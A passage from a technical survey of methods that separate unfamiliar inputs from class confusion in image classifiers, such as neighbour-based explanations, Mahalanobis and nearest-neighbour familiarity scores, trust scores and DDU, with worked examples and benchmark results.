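| E | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | dog (0.96, 0.03, 0.01); dog (0.98, 0.01, 0.01); dog (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | II, II, II |
| F | (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) | dog (0.02, 0.97, 0.01); cat (0.98, 0.01, 0.01); cat (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | I, III, III |

D and F have the same probability vector and the same cases. But the network gives D's nearest training examples the same split between cat and dog as D itself, so its predictions are uncertain throughout this region, as one would expect from class confusion.

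F's neighbours have confident predictions, and only F is in doubt. This suggests that F's neighbours aren't very close to it. If the features come from the layer just before the logits, the lead of "cat" over "dog" is $(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}})^\top z$, and the leads of two images with feature vectors $z$ and $z'$ can differ by at most

$$\lVert w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}} \rVert \, \lVert z - z' \rVert$$

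The lead, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, is 0.22 for both D and F. D's neighbours have leads within 0.33 of this value, while the leads of F's neighbours differ from it by at least 3.66. The distance from F to its nearest neighbour must therefore be at least 3.66 divided by the length of $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}$. F probably lies in a gap between the known cats and the known dogs, where there is little training data.

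An image can have the same softmax output as its nearest training images even when it is far from all of them. With 384 features and three classes, a feature vector can move in at least 381 independent directions without changing any logit. Matching softmax outputs are therefore weak evidence that an input is close to the training data.

E fits neither diagnosis. The network makes the same confident error on three similar training images labeled as dogs, so the region is familiar, and none of the softmax outputs there is close to an even split. The labels may be wrong and the pictures may really show cats, or all four dogs may be lying on a blanket that the network associates with cats. Someone has to look at the pictures to find out.

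### Neighbours at every layer

Looking up neighbours in a network's features predates the five cases. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) looked up an input's nearest training examples at every layer. They used the true labels of these neighbours to make a new prediction and to measure how well the training data support it. They did not check what the network predicted for the neighbours themselves.

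Their method finds the $k$ nearest training images at each layer $\lambda$ and collects their labels in $\Omega_\lambda$. For each candidate class $j$, it counts the neighbours with any other label:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\right|$$

This count, the nonconformity, is low if the neighbours support class $j$. To judge what counts as low, Papernot and McDaniel also compute the nonconformity of each image in a labelled calibration set that the network wasn't trained on, using the image's true class. The score $p_j$ is the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least as high as $\alpha(x,j)$. The method predicts the class with the highest $p_j$, and that value is the prediction's "credibility". Its "confidence" is 1 minus the second-highest $p_j$.

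Suppose a network has three layers and $k$ is 75, the value that Papernot and McDaniel chose, so a photograph has 225 neighbours. If 180 are cats, 40 are dogs and 5 are trucks, the nonconformity is 45 for "cat", 185 for "dog" and 220 for "truck". If 120 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 45 or more, the prediction "cat" has a credibility of 0.16. If only three have 185 or more, the prediction has a confidence of 0.996. "Cat" is clearly the best answer, but the training data support it less than they support the correct labels of most calibration images.

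Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers, and on traffic signs. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on all three. They then gave the MNIST network images of letters. The average credibility was 6%, while the average top softmax probability was 33%. For CIFAR-10 photographs shown to the house-number network, the averages were 15% and 52%.

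These pairs of numbers are on different scales. Ordinary test images usually had a top softmax probability above 0.8, so 33% is also low, and the averages don't show which score ranks foreign images better. But a credibility threshold has a clearer meaning than a softmax threshold. If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration set, rejecting images with a credibility below 0.1 should reject no more than about a tenth of them.

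Papernot and McDaniel describe both diagnoses, but low credibility doesn't tell them apart, because either problem can produce neighbours with mixed labels, which lower the credibility. In *How to know when machine learning does not know* (2019), a later explanation of the method, Papernot and Frosst take mixed labels as a sign that the input is ambiguous, and also use the resulting low credibility to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

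The count also doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are. If an unfamiliar image's 225 nearest neighbours are all cats, its nonconformity for "cat" is 0, the lowest possible, so its credibility is 1. This could easily happen, at least in the later layers, with the dogs that Li and colleagues showed to a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

Searching for neighbours in every layer can help locate an error inside the network. Papernot and McDaniel studied adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause a wrong prediction. In early layers the neighbours of such an image often belong to its true class, but in later layers they increasingly belong to the wrong one. Predicting the class from the neighbours' labels raised the digit network's accuracy against one attack from 0.7% to 94.4%, because enough neighbours still had the right label. Accuracy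 against another attack reached only 16.8%.

Papernot and McDaniel argue that every error must have such a turning point, since an image starts out in its correct class. Although the image itself does, its nearest neighbours may belong to other classes from the start. The CIFAR-10 cat's nearest neighbours by pixels, before the network had processed anything, were a deer and two birds.

The neighbours can also suggest causes that fit neither diagnosis. Other researchers had found that a well-known image network classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and took this as evidence of bias related to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten nearest training images labelled "basketball". Seven showed black players and three showed white players. The basketball was often in the air and similar in colour to the football. When they cropped the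 football out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours showed white tennis players, mostly dressed in white, on green lawns. The football therefore seems to have contributed to the error, though this doesn't rule out an effect of skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel searched only within the predicted class, so the neighbours can't show whether the photograph was closer to another class or far from all of them.

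### Networks that predict from training examples

An ordinary network doesn't consult its training images when it makes a prediction. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, therefore call inspecting the neighbours "only an approximation" of what such a network does. They replace the softmax layer with a vote among the training images, where $w$ is a weight that depends on the distance between two representations $h$ and $h_i$:

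$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = k} w(h, h_i)}{\sum_j w(h, h_j)}$$

The training images and their weights explain the whole prediction, but not why the network places two images close together. The fraction depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so an input far from all the training data can still get a high probability, as it can with the softmax function. Card and colleagues also use the distances themselves to measure how unusual an input is.

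Sit, Keith and Bergen (2024), in *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method*, keep the softmax but let it use only distances to training images. For each prediction, the network receives one example from every class, called a prototype. It computes the distance $d_i$ between the features of the test image and those of each prototype, and turns it into a closeness score:

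$$m_i = \log\left(\frac{d_i^2 + 1}{d_i^2 + 10^{-10}}\right)$$

An image's score for a prototype is about 23 at a distance of 0, 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 10. The network multiplies the scores by learned weights and applies the softmax. If the image is very far from every prototype, all the scores and logits approach 0, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. An ordinary softmax layer doesn't guarantee nearly equal probabilities for images far from the training data.

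To explain a prediction, Sit and colleagues draw 100 random sets of prototypes and record the predicted class for each set. In one example, the network misclassified a coat from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, when it used class centroids as prototypes. With random prototypes, its predictions were mostly split between "coat" and "shirt", and it tended to predict whichever of the two had the sampled prototype closer to the test image. For an easy picture of an ankle boot, all 100 predictions were correct.

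A split vote between coat and shirt suggests that the network is confusing the two classes, and a low closeness score for every class centroid suggests an unfamiliar input. Sit and colleagues tested whether the closeness score could distinguish handwritten digits from clothing in a network trained on clothing. It did so with an AUROC of 0.951, compared with 0.843 for an ordinary network. They did not use the vote and the closeness score together to sort errors.

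The modified network was about as accurate as an ordinary one, scoring 92.8% against 92.4% on FashionMNIST and 95.0% against 95.2% on CIFAR-10. But the method requires changing the network and its training, so it can't explain the errors of a network already in use. Sit and colleagues also note that each prototype is a whole image. The method can show that a coat resembles a certain shirt, but not whether the resemblance is in the collar or the sleeves.

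### Maps of predictions

These methods all examine one input at a time. Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022), in *Topological structure of complex predictions*, instead map a whole dataset using both feature vectors and probability vectors. For image datasets, they link each image to its five nearest neighbours in feature space and smooth the probabilities across the links. They then find the class whose probability varies most within a group of images, and split the group into two slightly overlapping halves, one with high probability for that class and one with low. Images that are no longer connected form separate groups. The splitting continues until the groups are small, with a limit of 25 images in one experiment. Each group becomes a point on the map, and two points are joined if their groups share an image.

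The map also gives an estimate of where the network is wrong. The algorithm spreads the known labels of the training images along the links for 10 or 20 steps. An image's estimated error is 1 minus the share of its predicted class among the labels that reach it. If an image has links to three training dogs and one training cat, and the network classifies it as a cat, its estimated error after one step is 0.75. On an artificial dataset of 1,000 points in three classes, this estimate detected errors with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the top softmax probability.

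Liu and colleagues applied the method to a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. In the region for petrol pumps they found seven pictures of cars labelled "cassette player", possibly because the cars came from sales listings that mentioned one. When they retrained the network 100 times, its predictions differed from the label for only 1.3 of the seven pictures on average, so a list of the network's errors would have missed most of them. In all 100 runs, at least four of the seven appeared close together on the map, next to images from another class, and in 74 runs all seven did. The researchers had already found these pictures by eye, so the runs show that the pattern is stable, but not that someone unaware of it would notice it.

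On another map, of products sold on Amazon, the classes "Routers" and "Networking Products" overlapped heavily, and a more advanced network confused them in the same way. Since a router is a networking product, the confusion has to be fixed by changing the labels rather than by improving the network.

These maps are less suitable for finding unfamiliar inputs, because the algorithm links every image to its nearest neighbours, however far away they are, and merges any group of five or fewer images into a nearby one. Liu and colleagues do this because a map with many isolated points is hard to read, but it means that a single infrared photograph of a cat among daylight photographs would be attached to some ordinary group. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies topology more directly to this problem, and reports that topological measures of a network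 reflect how new data relate to its training data.

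## Measuring how familiar an input is to the network

To decide whether an infrared picture of a cat at a pet flap is unfamiliar to the network, an engineer needs a measure of how far the picture lies from the training data and a rule for when that distance is too large. The main familiarity scores use the picture's distance to each class centroid, its distance to one particular neighbour in the training data, or the density of training images around it.

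### Distance to the class centroids

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the feature vectors of the training images in each class to get a centroid $\mu_c$. They could then take the Euclidean distance from a new image's feature vector $z$ to each centroid, but some features vary much more within a class than others. If one feature usually varies by about 1 and another by about 0.1, a deviation of 1 is ordinary in the first and extreme in the second. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

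$$D_c^2 = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c) \qquad M(x) = -\min_c D_c^2$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shows how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance and adds the results. The familiarity score $M$ is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest centroid, so a value far below zero means the input is unfamiliar.

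The method assumes that the feature vectors of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape and differ only in their centres. If that is true and the classes are equally common, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(-D_c^2/2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-D_{c'}^2/2)}$$

Multiplying out $D_c^2$ gives $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the fraction. The other two terms are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of an ordinary logit. Lee and colleagues take this match as a reason to expect Gaussian features in a network with a softmax layer. Gaussian features do imply this form, but a network can have a softmax layer without them. Their experiments give some support for the expectation, since choosing the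 class with the nearest centroid was about as accurate as the softmax layer on three datasets.

The term that cancels in the softmax can be very large for an input far from every class, but its size does not affect the output.

### A confused point and an unfamiliar one

Suppose a network has two features and two classes. The centroid for cats is (0, 0) and the centroid for dogs is (4, 0). In both classes the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 0.01.

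| | Point A, at (2, 0) | Point B, at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance to cats | 4 | 100 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance to dogs | 4 | 116 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.5 | 0.9997 |
| Euclidean distance to the nearest centroid | 2 | 1 |

Point A is a case of class confusion because it lies halfway between the classes, at an ordinary distance from each. About 13.5% of cats lie at least as far from the cat centroid. Point B is unfamiliar because its second feature is ten standard deviations from normal, where practically no cat or dog would land. The classifier still assigns B a probability of almost 1 of being a cat, because that probability depends only on the difference between B's squared distances to the two class centroids, which is 16.

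Euclidean distance wrongly ranks A as less familiar than B. In a real network, the diagnosis can also depend on how the score scales the features.

The right threshold depends on the number of features. With two Gaussian features, 95% of a class lies within a squared distance of 5.99, but with 384 features, the average squared distance of an ordinary member is 384. Real feature clouds are also never exactly Gaussian, so researchers usually compute the scores of ordinary images and choose the threshold that 95% of them pass. This flags one ordinary image in twenty as unfamiliar, or about ten false alarms a day if the pet flap takes 200 ordinary pictures.

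Lee and colleagues tested the score on a CIFAR-10 network, with photographs of house numbers as the foreign images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the top softmax probability rejected 32.5% of the house numbers and the basic Mahalanobis score rejected 54.5%. They raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96.4% by adding a small, calculated disturbance to each image before scoring it and by combining the scores from all the network's layers. Early layers often detected foreign images better than the last one, but their distances explain a misclassification less precisely. A large distance in an early layer probably means the image has unusual colours or textures, which may have nothing to do with why the network chose the wrong class.

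### Nearest training examples and density

A class whose members look very different from one another may not form a single round cloud. The pet flap's daylight cats might form one group of cats facing the camera and another of cats seen from behind, with the centroid in the empty space between them. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid centroids altogether. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example:

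$$r_k(x) = \lVert \bar z - \bar z_{(k)} \rVert \qquad \bar z = z / \lVert z \rVert$$

For CIFAR-10 they chose $k = 50$, so a handful of odd training images can't make an input look familiar. They set the threshold from ordinary images alone, again typically so that 95% pass. The score assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, but it does assume that only the direction of a feature vector matters. If an image activates all the features of a training image at half the strength, the distance between the two is zero.

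Sun and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption statistically, and the classes failed the test. With thousands of images per class, such a test also picks up deviations too small to matter, so the results on detecting foreign images are better evidence. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, the share of foreign images wrongly accepted averaged 37.9% with the Mahalanobis distance and 30.8% with the $k$-th neighbour across five collections. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five, including house numbers (9.2% against 24.5%), but its average was worse because it did very badly on two collections of scenes (67.7% against 25.3%, and 83.5% against 50.9%). The $k$-th neighbour looks like the safer choice when the kind of foreign image is unknown.

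The training method made a bigger difference than the choice of score. When Sun and colleagues used a training method that pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the $k$-th neighbour score wrongly accepted only 11.1% of unfamiliar inputs.

Kernel density estimation uses every training example instead of a single neighbour. With a Gaussian kernel and $d$ features, the estimate is

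$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n\,(2\pi)^{d/2} h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly a training example's contribution decreases with distance. If $h$ is 1, the exponential is 0.61 for an example at distance 1 and about 0.000004 for one at distance 5. A very small bandwidth makes every new image look unfamiliar, while a very large one makes even images that fall between classes look familiar. The method uses one bandwidth for the whole feature space, which probably doesn't suit data where some classes are much more varied than others.

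Densities are hard to interpret when there are many features. The distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th neighbour also gives a density estimate, proportional to $k/(n\,r_k^d)$. With $d = 384$ features, doubling that distance divides the estimated density by $2^{384}$, or about $4 \times 10^{115}$. The ranking is still meaningful, but the ratio between two densities isn't a sensible measure of how much less familiar one input is.

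A network can also learn the density. Dietterich and Guyer describe OpenHybrid, which trains a softmax classifier and a density model together on the same features and treats a low density as a sign of novelty. However, some density models give foreign images a higher density than images from the training distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute this to errors in the estimated density. They also prove that no detector can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which foreign inputs will turn up. Each familiarity score assumes that foreign inputs will differ from the training data in something the network's features measure. An engineer can also sort new mistakes by estimating a separate density for each type of past mistake.

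### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use relative distance. They divide the distance from the input to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class:

$$\xi(x) = \frac{d(x, H_{\text{other}})}{d(x, H_{\text{predicted}})}$$

Here $H$ is the set of a class's training examples left after a filter removes those in the sparsest regions, since these examples may be outliers or mislabelled. A trust score below 1 means the input is closer to another class than to the predicted one, which is a good reason to doubt the prediction.

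The ratio loses the scale of the distances. An input at distance 1 from the predicted class and 2 from the nearest other class has a trust score of 2, and so does an input at distances 100 and 200. The filter doesn't fix this, because it removes unusual training examples but doesn't measure whether the new input is unusual.

Unfamiliar inputs often get low trust scores, which makes it look as if the network confuses two classes. With Mahalanobis distances to the centroids, point A has a trust score of exactly 1, and point B has a score of $\sqrt{116}/\sqrt{100}$, or about 1.08. As an input moves away from both classes along the second feature, the two distances become nearly equal and the ratio approaches 1. The trust score therefore correctly casts doubt on B, unlike the softmax probability of 0.9997, but anyone who read the low score as a sign of class confusion would misdiagnose B. Reporting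 the distance to the predicted class next to the ratio would distinguish the two points.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when its trust score is high and probably disagrees when the score is low. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because even the best possible classifier will often be wrong in a region where cats and dogs overlap. In their experiments, the trust score identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own confidence when the data had a small or moderate number of features. Data with many features was harder, and distances in later layers generally worked better than distances in earlier ones.

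### Nearest Neighbor Guidance

Confidence and distance have complementary weaknesses as detectors. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a network that knows cats and dogs and receives a picture of a fox. If the fox lands in the narrow gap between the two classes, its distance to the training data is small, but the network's confidence is low. For an image far from everything, the network may be very confident, but the distance is large. They multiply the two signals:

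$$S(x) = S_{\text{base}}(x) \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}\, \text{sim}(z_{(i)}, z)$$

The base confidence is normally the log of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which keeps the logits' overall level, while softmax removes it. The second factor is the average cosine similarity between the input and $k$ training images, with each similarity weighted by the network's confidence $s_{(i)}$ in that training image. Park and colleagues used ten neighbours from a random 1% of the training set.

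Suppose the neighbours all have a confidence of 10. An ordinary cat with a confidence of 10 and an average similarity of 0.95 scores 95. A fox with a confidence of 5 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 45, and so does an infrared cat with a confidence of 9 and a similarity of 0.5. The system would rightly flag both the fox and the infrared cat, but an explanation has to keep confidence and similarity separate, because the two inputs get the same score for different reasons.

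The combined score worked well as a detector in tests by Park and colleagues. On a common ImageNet network (ResNet-50), averaged over five collections of foreign images, the base confidence wrongly accepted 40.0% of the images, the $k$-th neighbour distance 42.7%, and the combined score 27.8%. On a small network designed for speed, however, the combined score accepted 65.9%, slightly more than the Mahalanobis distance did.

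### Absence of familiar features

All of these scores depend on the features that the network learned for separating its known classes. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that detectors mainly respond to the absence of familiar features. The hypothesis mostly concerns the largest logit, but they argue that it also explains how the Mahalanobis distance behaves.

Feature vectors of new objects tend to be shorter than those of known objects, which is the first piece of evidence. Several research groups have found this in networks trained in quite different ways. In plots of the feature space, the known classes form clusters around the outside, and the new objects lie mostly in the middle. New objects also activate fewer features, which may explain why their vectors are shorter.

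The background could also produce short vectors, so Dietterich and Guyer used their blurring experiment to identify the features that respond to the object. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs, birds and trains, and tested it on 857 pictures from seven others, including cats, buses and sofas. For the picture with the lowest top logit, they compared each feature's contribution to that logit with its average contribution for known images. Features that normally activate for the object and raise the class's logit accounted for a drop of 6.23. Features that are normally inactive when the object is present, and lower the class's logit when active, accounted for another 1.11. The other two kinds of object-related feature together accounted for only 0.18.

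Across all 857 pictures, almost all the variation in the score came from the features that normally support the class. In the pictures that looked least novel, which a detector would miss, these features were more active than they are on average for the known class.

The blurring left the outline of each object intact, so the experiment may have missed features that respond only to shape. It also covers only one network in detail. The hypothesis is compatible with the success of the $k$-th neighbour score, even though that score ignores the length of the feature vector, because the vector changes direction as well as length if only some of the familiar features are missing.

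### New features that the network ignores

The hypothesis predicts two kinds of false negative. In the first, a new object activates familiar features, as when dogs activated some of the same features as cats in a network trained without dogs. In the second, the input has all the familiar features plus something new. If the cat comes to the flap with a mouse in its mouth, every cat feature can be active as usual. Telling cats from dogs doesn't require a feature for mice, so the picture may look completely familiar to a network trained only for that task.

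Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to measure the part of an image that the network leaves unused. They use a B-cos network, whose computation for any one image reduces to a single linear map. This map shows which patterns in the image the network responded to. Their novelty score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the image and those patterns, and they add it to an ordinary familiarity score based on the two nearest training images.

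On eight benchmarks where one class counts as normal and everything else as an anomaly, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method. Sivaprasad and Fritz report up to 40% fewer false negatives on difficult benchmarks. But on images of industrial products with small defects, their method reached only 0.893, compared with 0.991 for a specialised method that compares images patch by patch. This is disappointing because these images are the closest to the example of the cat with the mouse, where a small new detail appears in an otherwise normal picture.

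Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that some of the missing information is in the features but gets lost when the network multiplies them by the weights for a class. Features that help recognise trucks have weights near zero for "cat", so unusual activity in them hardly affects the cat logit. Under the attenuation hypothesis, a good detector should use the features both before and after this multiplication.

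Rabinowitz and colleagues compute their score, COSTARR, by joining the feature vector $F$ and the weighted features $F \odot W_m$ for the predicted class $m$ into one vector. They take the cosine similarity between this vector and the average vector for class $m$, rescale it to between 0 and 1, and multiply it by the normalised top logit. For one ImageNet class, they compared 40 ordinary images with the 40 foreign images that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the ordinary images and 8.14 for the foreign ones, but the average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

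COSTARR had the highest accuracy on all five networks and all four main collections of foreign images. On the Hiera-H network and a collection of carefully checked foreign images, its accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 75.8% for the previous best method and 74.4% for the top softmax probability. Accuracy here includes both classifying known images correctly and rejecting foreign ones.

The evidence that both kinds of features are necessary is weaker. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested versions with parts of the score removed, using a measure that covers all thresholds. On Hiera-H and the same collection, the full score reached 0.812, the unweighted features alone 0.809, and the weighted features alone 0.807. On the older ResNet-50, the full score reached 0.699, the unweighted features alone 0.681, and the weighted features alone only 0.365. Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing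 the unweighted features with a class average, much as Lee and colleagues did in 2018.

COSTARR also gives low scores to many ordinary images that the network misclassifies, because it compares them with the average of the wrong class. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that this may be useful, since a system should reject errors of either kind. But it is a drawback for diagnosis, because a misclassified dog can get the same score as a hedgehog.

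### Why the network chose that class

Even a perfect familiarity score would not fully explain a misclassification. If the network classifies a hedgehog as a dog, the hedgehog's distance from the training data may explain why the network misclassified it, but not why the output was "dog" instead of "cat".

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, tested the simplest explanation, that the network gives an unfamiliar image the label of the nearest training image. They left one class out of the training data, showed its images to the trained network, and counted how often the prediction matched the nearest training image's label, which they call nearest category generalization. They measured distance first in pixels and then in the features of a separate network trained on the same known classes. The table shows the average results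 for standard training and the agreement expected from uniform random guessing.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Nearest by pixels | Nearest by features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 24% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes) | 5% | 18% | 66% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 1% | 4% | 12% |

The network and the nearest-neighbour rule always agree more often than random guessing would, but that is a weak standard. Suppose the digit 9 was left out of training, and each answers "4" for 70% of the nines. They would agree on at least 49% of the nines even if their answers for individual images were unrelated. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect a general resemblance between classes rather than the position of each image. On the ImageNet classes, the network's label differed from the nearest neighbour's in 88% of cases, even when the neighbour was found by comparing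 features.

Training also affects the agreement by pixels. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 24% to between 34% and 37% when Yang and colleagues trained networks to keep their predictions stable under small changes to an image. The pixel distances between the unseen images and the training images had not changed, but the networks assigned some of the unseen images to different classes, so distance alone could not have determined those choices. The new training also did not cover the unseen images directly, since almost all of them lay well outside the small regions around the training images where predictions were stable.

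An explanation of the hedgehog error therefore needs to cover at least how far the image is from the training data and which features it shares with dogs. The labels of the image's nearest neighbours give a first hint about those shared features.

### The state of the benchmarks

By 2024, scores on small benchmarks for detecting new classes were close to their limit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition*, reported an AUROC of 0.997 for unseen digits on MNIST, but only 0.836 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In their comparison, OpenMax scored 0.576 on TinyImageNet, no better than the top softmax probability at 0.577. Much of the later progress came from better training. A well-trained classifier that used its largest logit as the score reached 0.830.

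Larger benchmarks also contain many mistakes. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an audit that found ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the Places images and 20% of the Textures images that were supposed to contain none. Both collections were among the five used to test Nearest Neighbor Guidance. These mistakes penalise a detector for correctly recognising such an image as familiar. Another widely used set of "unknown" classes overlapped with ImageNet by more than 40%.

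The ranking of methods also depends on the test. In the 2025 comparison by Rabinowitz and colleagues, each method's threshold was fixed in advance on separate images. Nearest Neighbor Guidance scored below the plain top softmax probability on every network and every main collection. With ResNet-50 on the carefully checked images, its accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 67.5% for the top softmax probability. It also did worse on the measure that covers all thresholds, so the preset threshold can't be the only reason. Part of the difference is probably because the comparison counts correct classification as well as detection, and the top softmax probability is fairly good at flagging ordinary errors.

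None of these benchmarks tests whether a score distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from confused ones. They only divide images into known and foreign, so a detector gets full credit for rejecting a foreign image even when it does so for the wrong reason. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, criticises computer vision research for usually dealing with one type of novelty at a time, and presents a benchmark of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras that includes several. On this benchmark, a system has to detect novelty, identify its type, and choose a suitable response.

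## Sorting errors into unfamiliar, borderline and repeatedly mistaken

A familiarity score and a probability vector measure different things, so a system that keeps both can use them to sort its doubtful predictions. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, propose a simple method of this kind, DDU for short. It recognises unfamiliar inputs by their low density in feature space and ambiguous ones by the entropy of the softmax output:

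$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally probable. With two classes, its maximum is $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

### Density first, then entropy

After training, DDU fits a Gaussian cloud to the feature vectors of each class. Each class gets its own covariance matrix, whereas Lee and colleagues used one matrix for all of them. The density of a new feature vector $z$ is the sum over all classes, weighted by how common each class is:

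$$q(z) = \sum_c q(c)\, q(z \mid c)$$

If the density is low, the input is unfamiliar and the system shouldn't rely on the prediction, whatever the entropy. If the density is high, low entropy means the input is clear and high entropy means it is ambiguous.

The order matters because an unfamiliar input can have almost any entropy. Point B in the earlier two-feature example was unfamiliar, yet its entropy was close to 0.

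Mukhoti and colleagues explain the problem with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. Two such networks at the pet flap might both give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 for a badly blurred daylight photograph. For the infrared cat, one might give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class in both pictures, with an entropy of 0.693. But each network's own entropy for the infrared picture is only 0.056, so an engineer with only one of the networks would see a confident prediction.

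This follows from a general formula. For $N$ networks with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_N$ and average prediction $\bar p$,

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n) + I$$

The last term, the mutual information $I$, measures how much the networks disagree. If two inputs have the same total but the networks disagree more about the first, the first must have a lower average entropy, so at least one network must give it a lower entropy than it gives the second. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that a single network's entropy is an unreliable measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

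To test the method, Mukhoti and colleagues made Dirty-MNIST, which combines ordinary digits with artificial ones that have more than one plausible reading, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar images. The entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but the clothing had entropies across the whole range. The density separated clothing from digits, but clear and ambiguous digits had similar densities. When they trained on larger parts of the dataset, the density rose and the entropy stayed about the same, as expected if density reflects missing data and entropy reflects ambiguity.

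The density worked only with a suitable network. In two older designs, the clothing and the digits overlapped in feature space, a problem called feature collapse. DDU tries to prevent this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. If the part a layer adds to its input changes by at most half as much as the input does, two inputs that are 1 apart stay between 0.5 and 1.5 apart, so they can't collapse onto the same point.

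### Evidence on larger and less artificial data

Separating the two signals should help decide which images a person labels next. Mukhoti and colleagues tried this on a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits. Selecting low-density images for labelling brought a network to 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples. Selecting high-entropy images kept adding ambiguous digits, so accuracy never got much above 50%.

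Few real datasets contain 60 ambiguous examples for every clear one. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on other data in *probly*, a software package with a large benchmark. On a set of letters described by numerical measurements, choosing examples by DDU's density gave an average accuracy of 0.943 over the labelling rounds, compared with 0.934 for random choice. On an artificial dataset with five classes, it gave 0.693, far below the 0.875 for random choice. Examples near a class boundary can also be worth labelling, and choosing only unfamiliar examples misses them.

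The density is also a weaker detector on large problems. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as foreign images, Mukhoti and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.979 for the density and 0.944 for the entropy. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a difficult set of foreign images called ImageNet-O, the figures were 0.594 and 0.507. Hofman and colleagues found that DDU beat a plain network on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DDU was slightly better for foreign images unlike the known classes (0.798 against 0.779) but clearly worse for similar ones (0.681 against 0.777).

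*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet photographs with mild corruptions such as noise and blur. DDU was the worst at distinguishing the corrupted photographs from the originals, with an AUROC of 0.675. Checking the density before the entropy is sound, but on ImageNet the density check misses many unfamiliar images.

### A record of past mistakes

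DDU has no category for a confident error in a familiar region. Photograph E shows a dog that the network confidently classified as a cat, and it lies near three training photographs of dogs with the same error. It would have high density and low entropy, so DDU would accept the prediction. To catch such an error, the system needs information about where the network has been wrong before.

The confusion density matrix of Sun and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the $k$-th neighbour score) is a record of this kind. It is the core of their method DAUC, a density-based approach for categorising uncertainty, which works as follows:

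1. Compute the feature vectors of the training images and of a separate set of labelled validation images.
2. Measure how densely the training images surround the new input.
3. Sort the validation images into groups by true class and predicted class, so that dogs classified as dogs form one group and dogs classified as cats another.
4. Measure how close the new input lies to each group.
5. Combine these numbers into three scores and compare each with a threshold.

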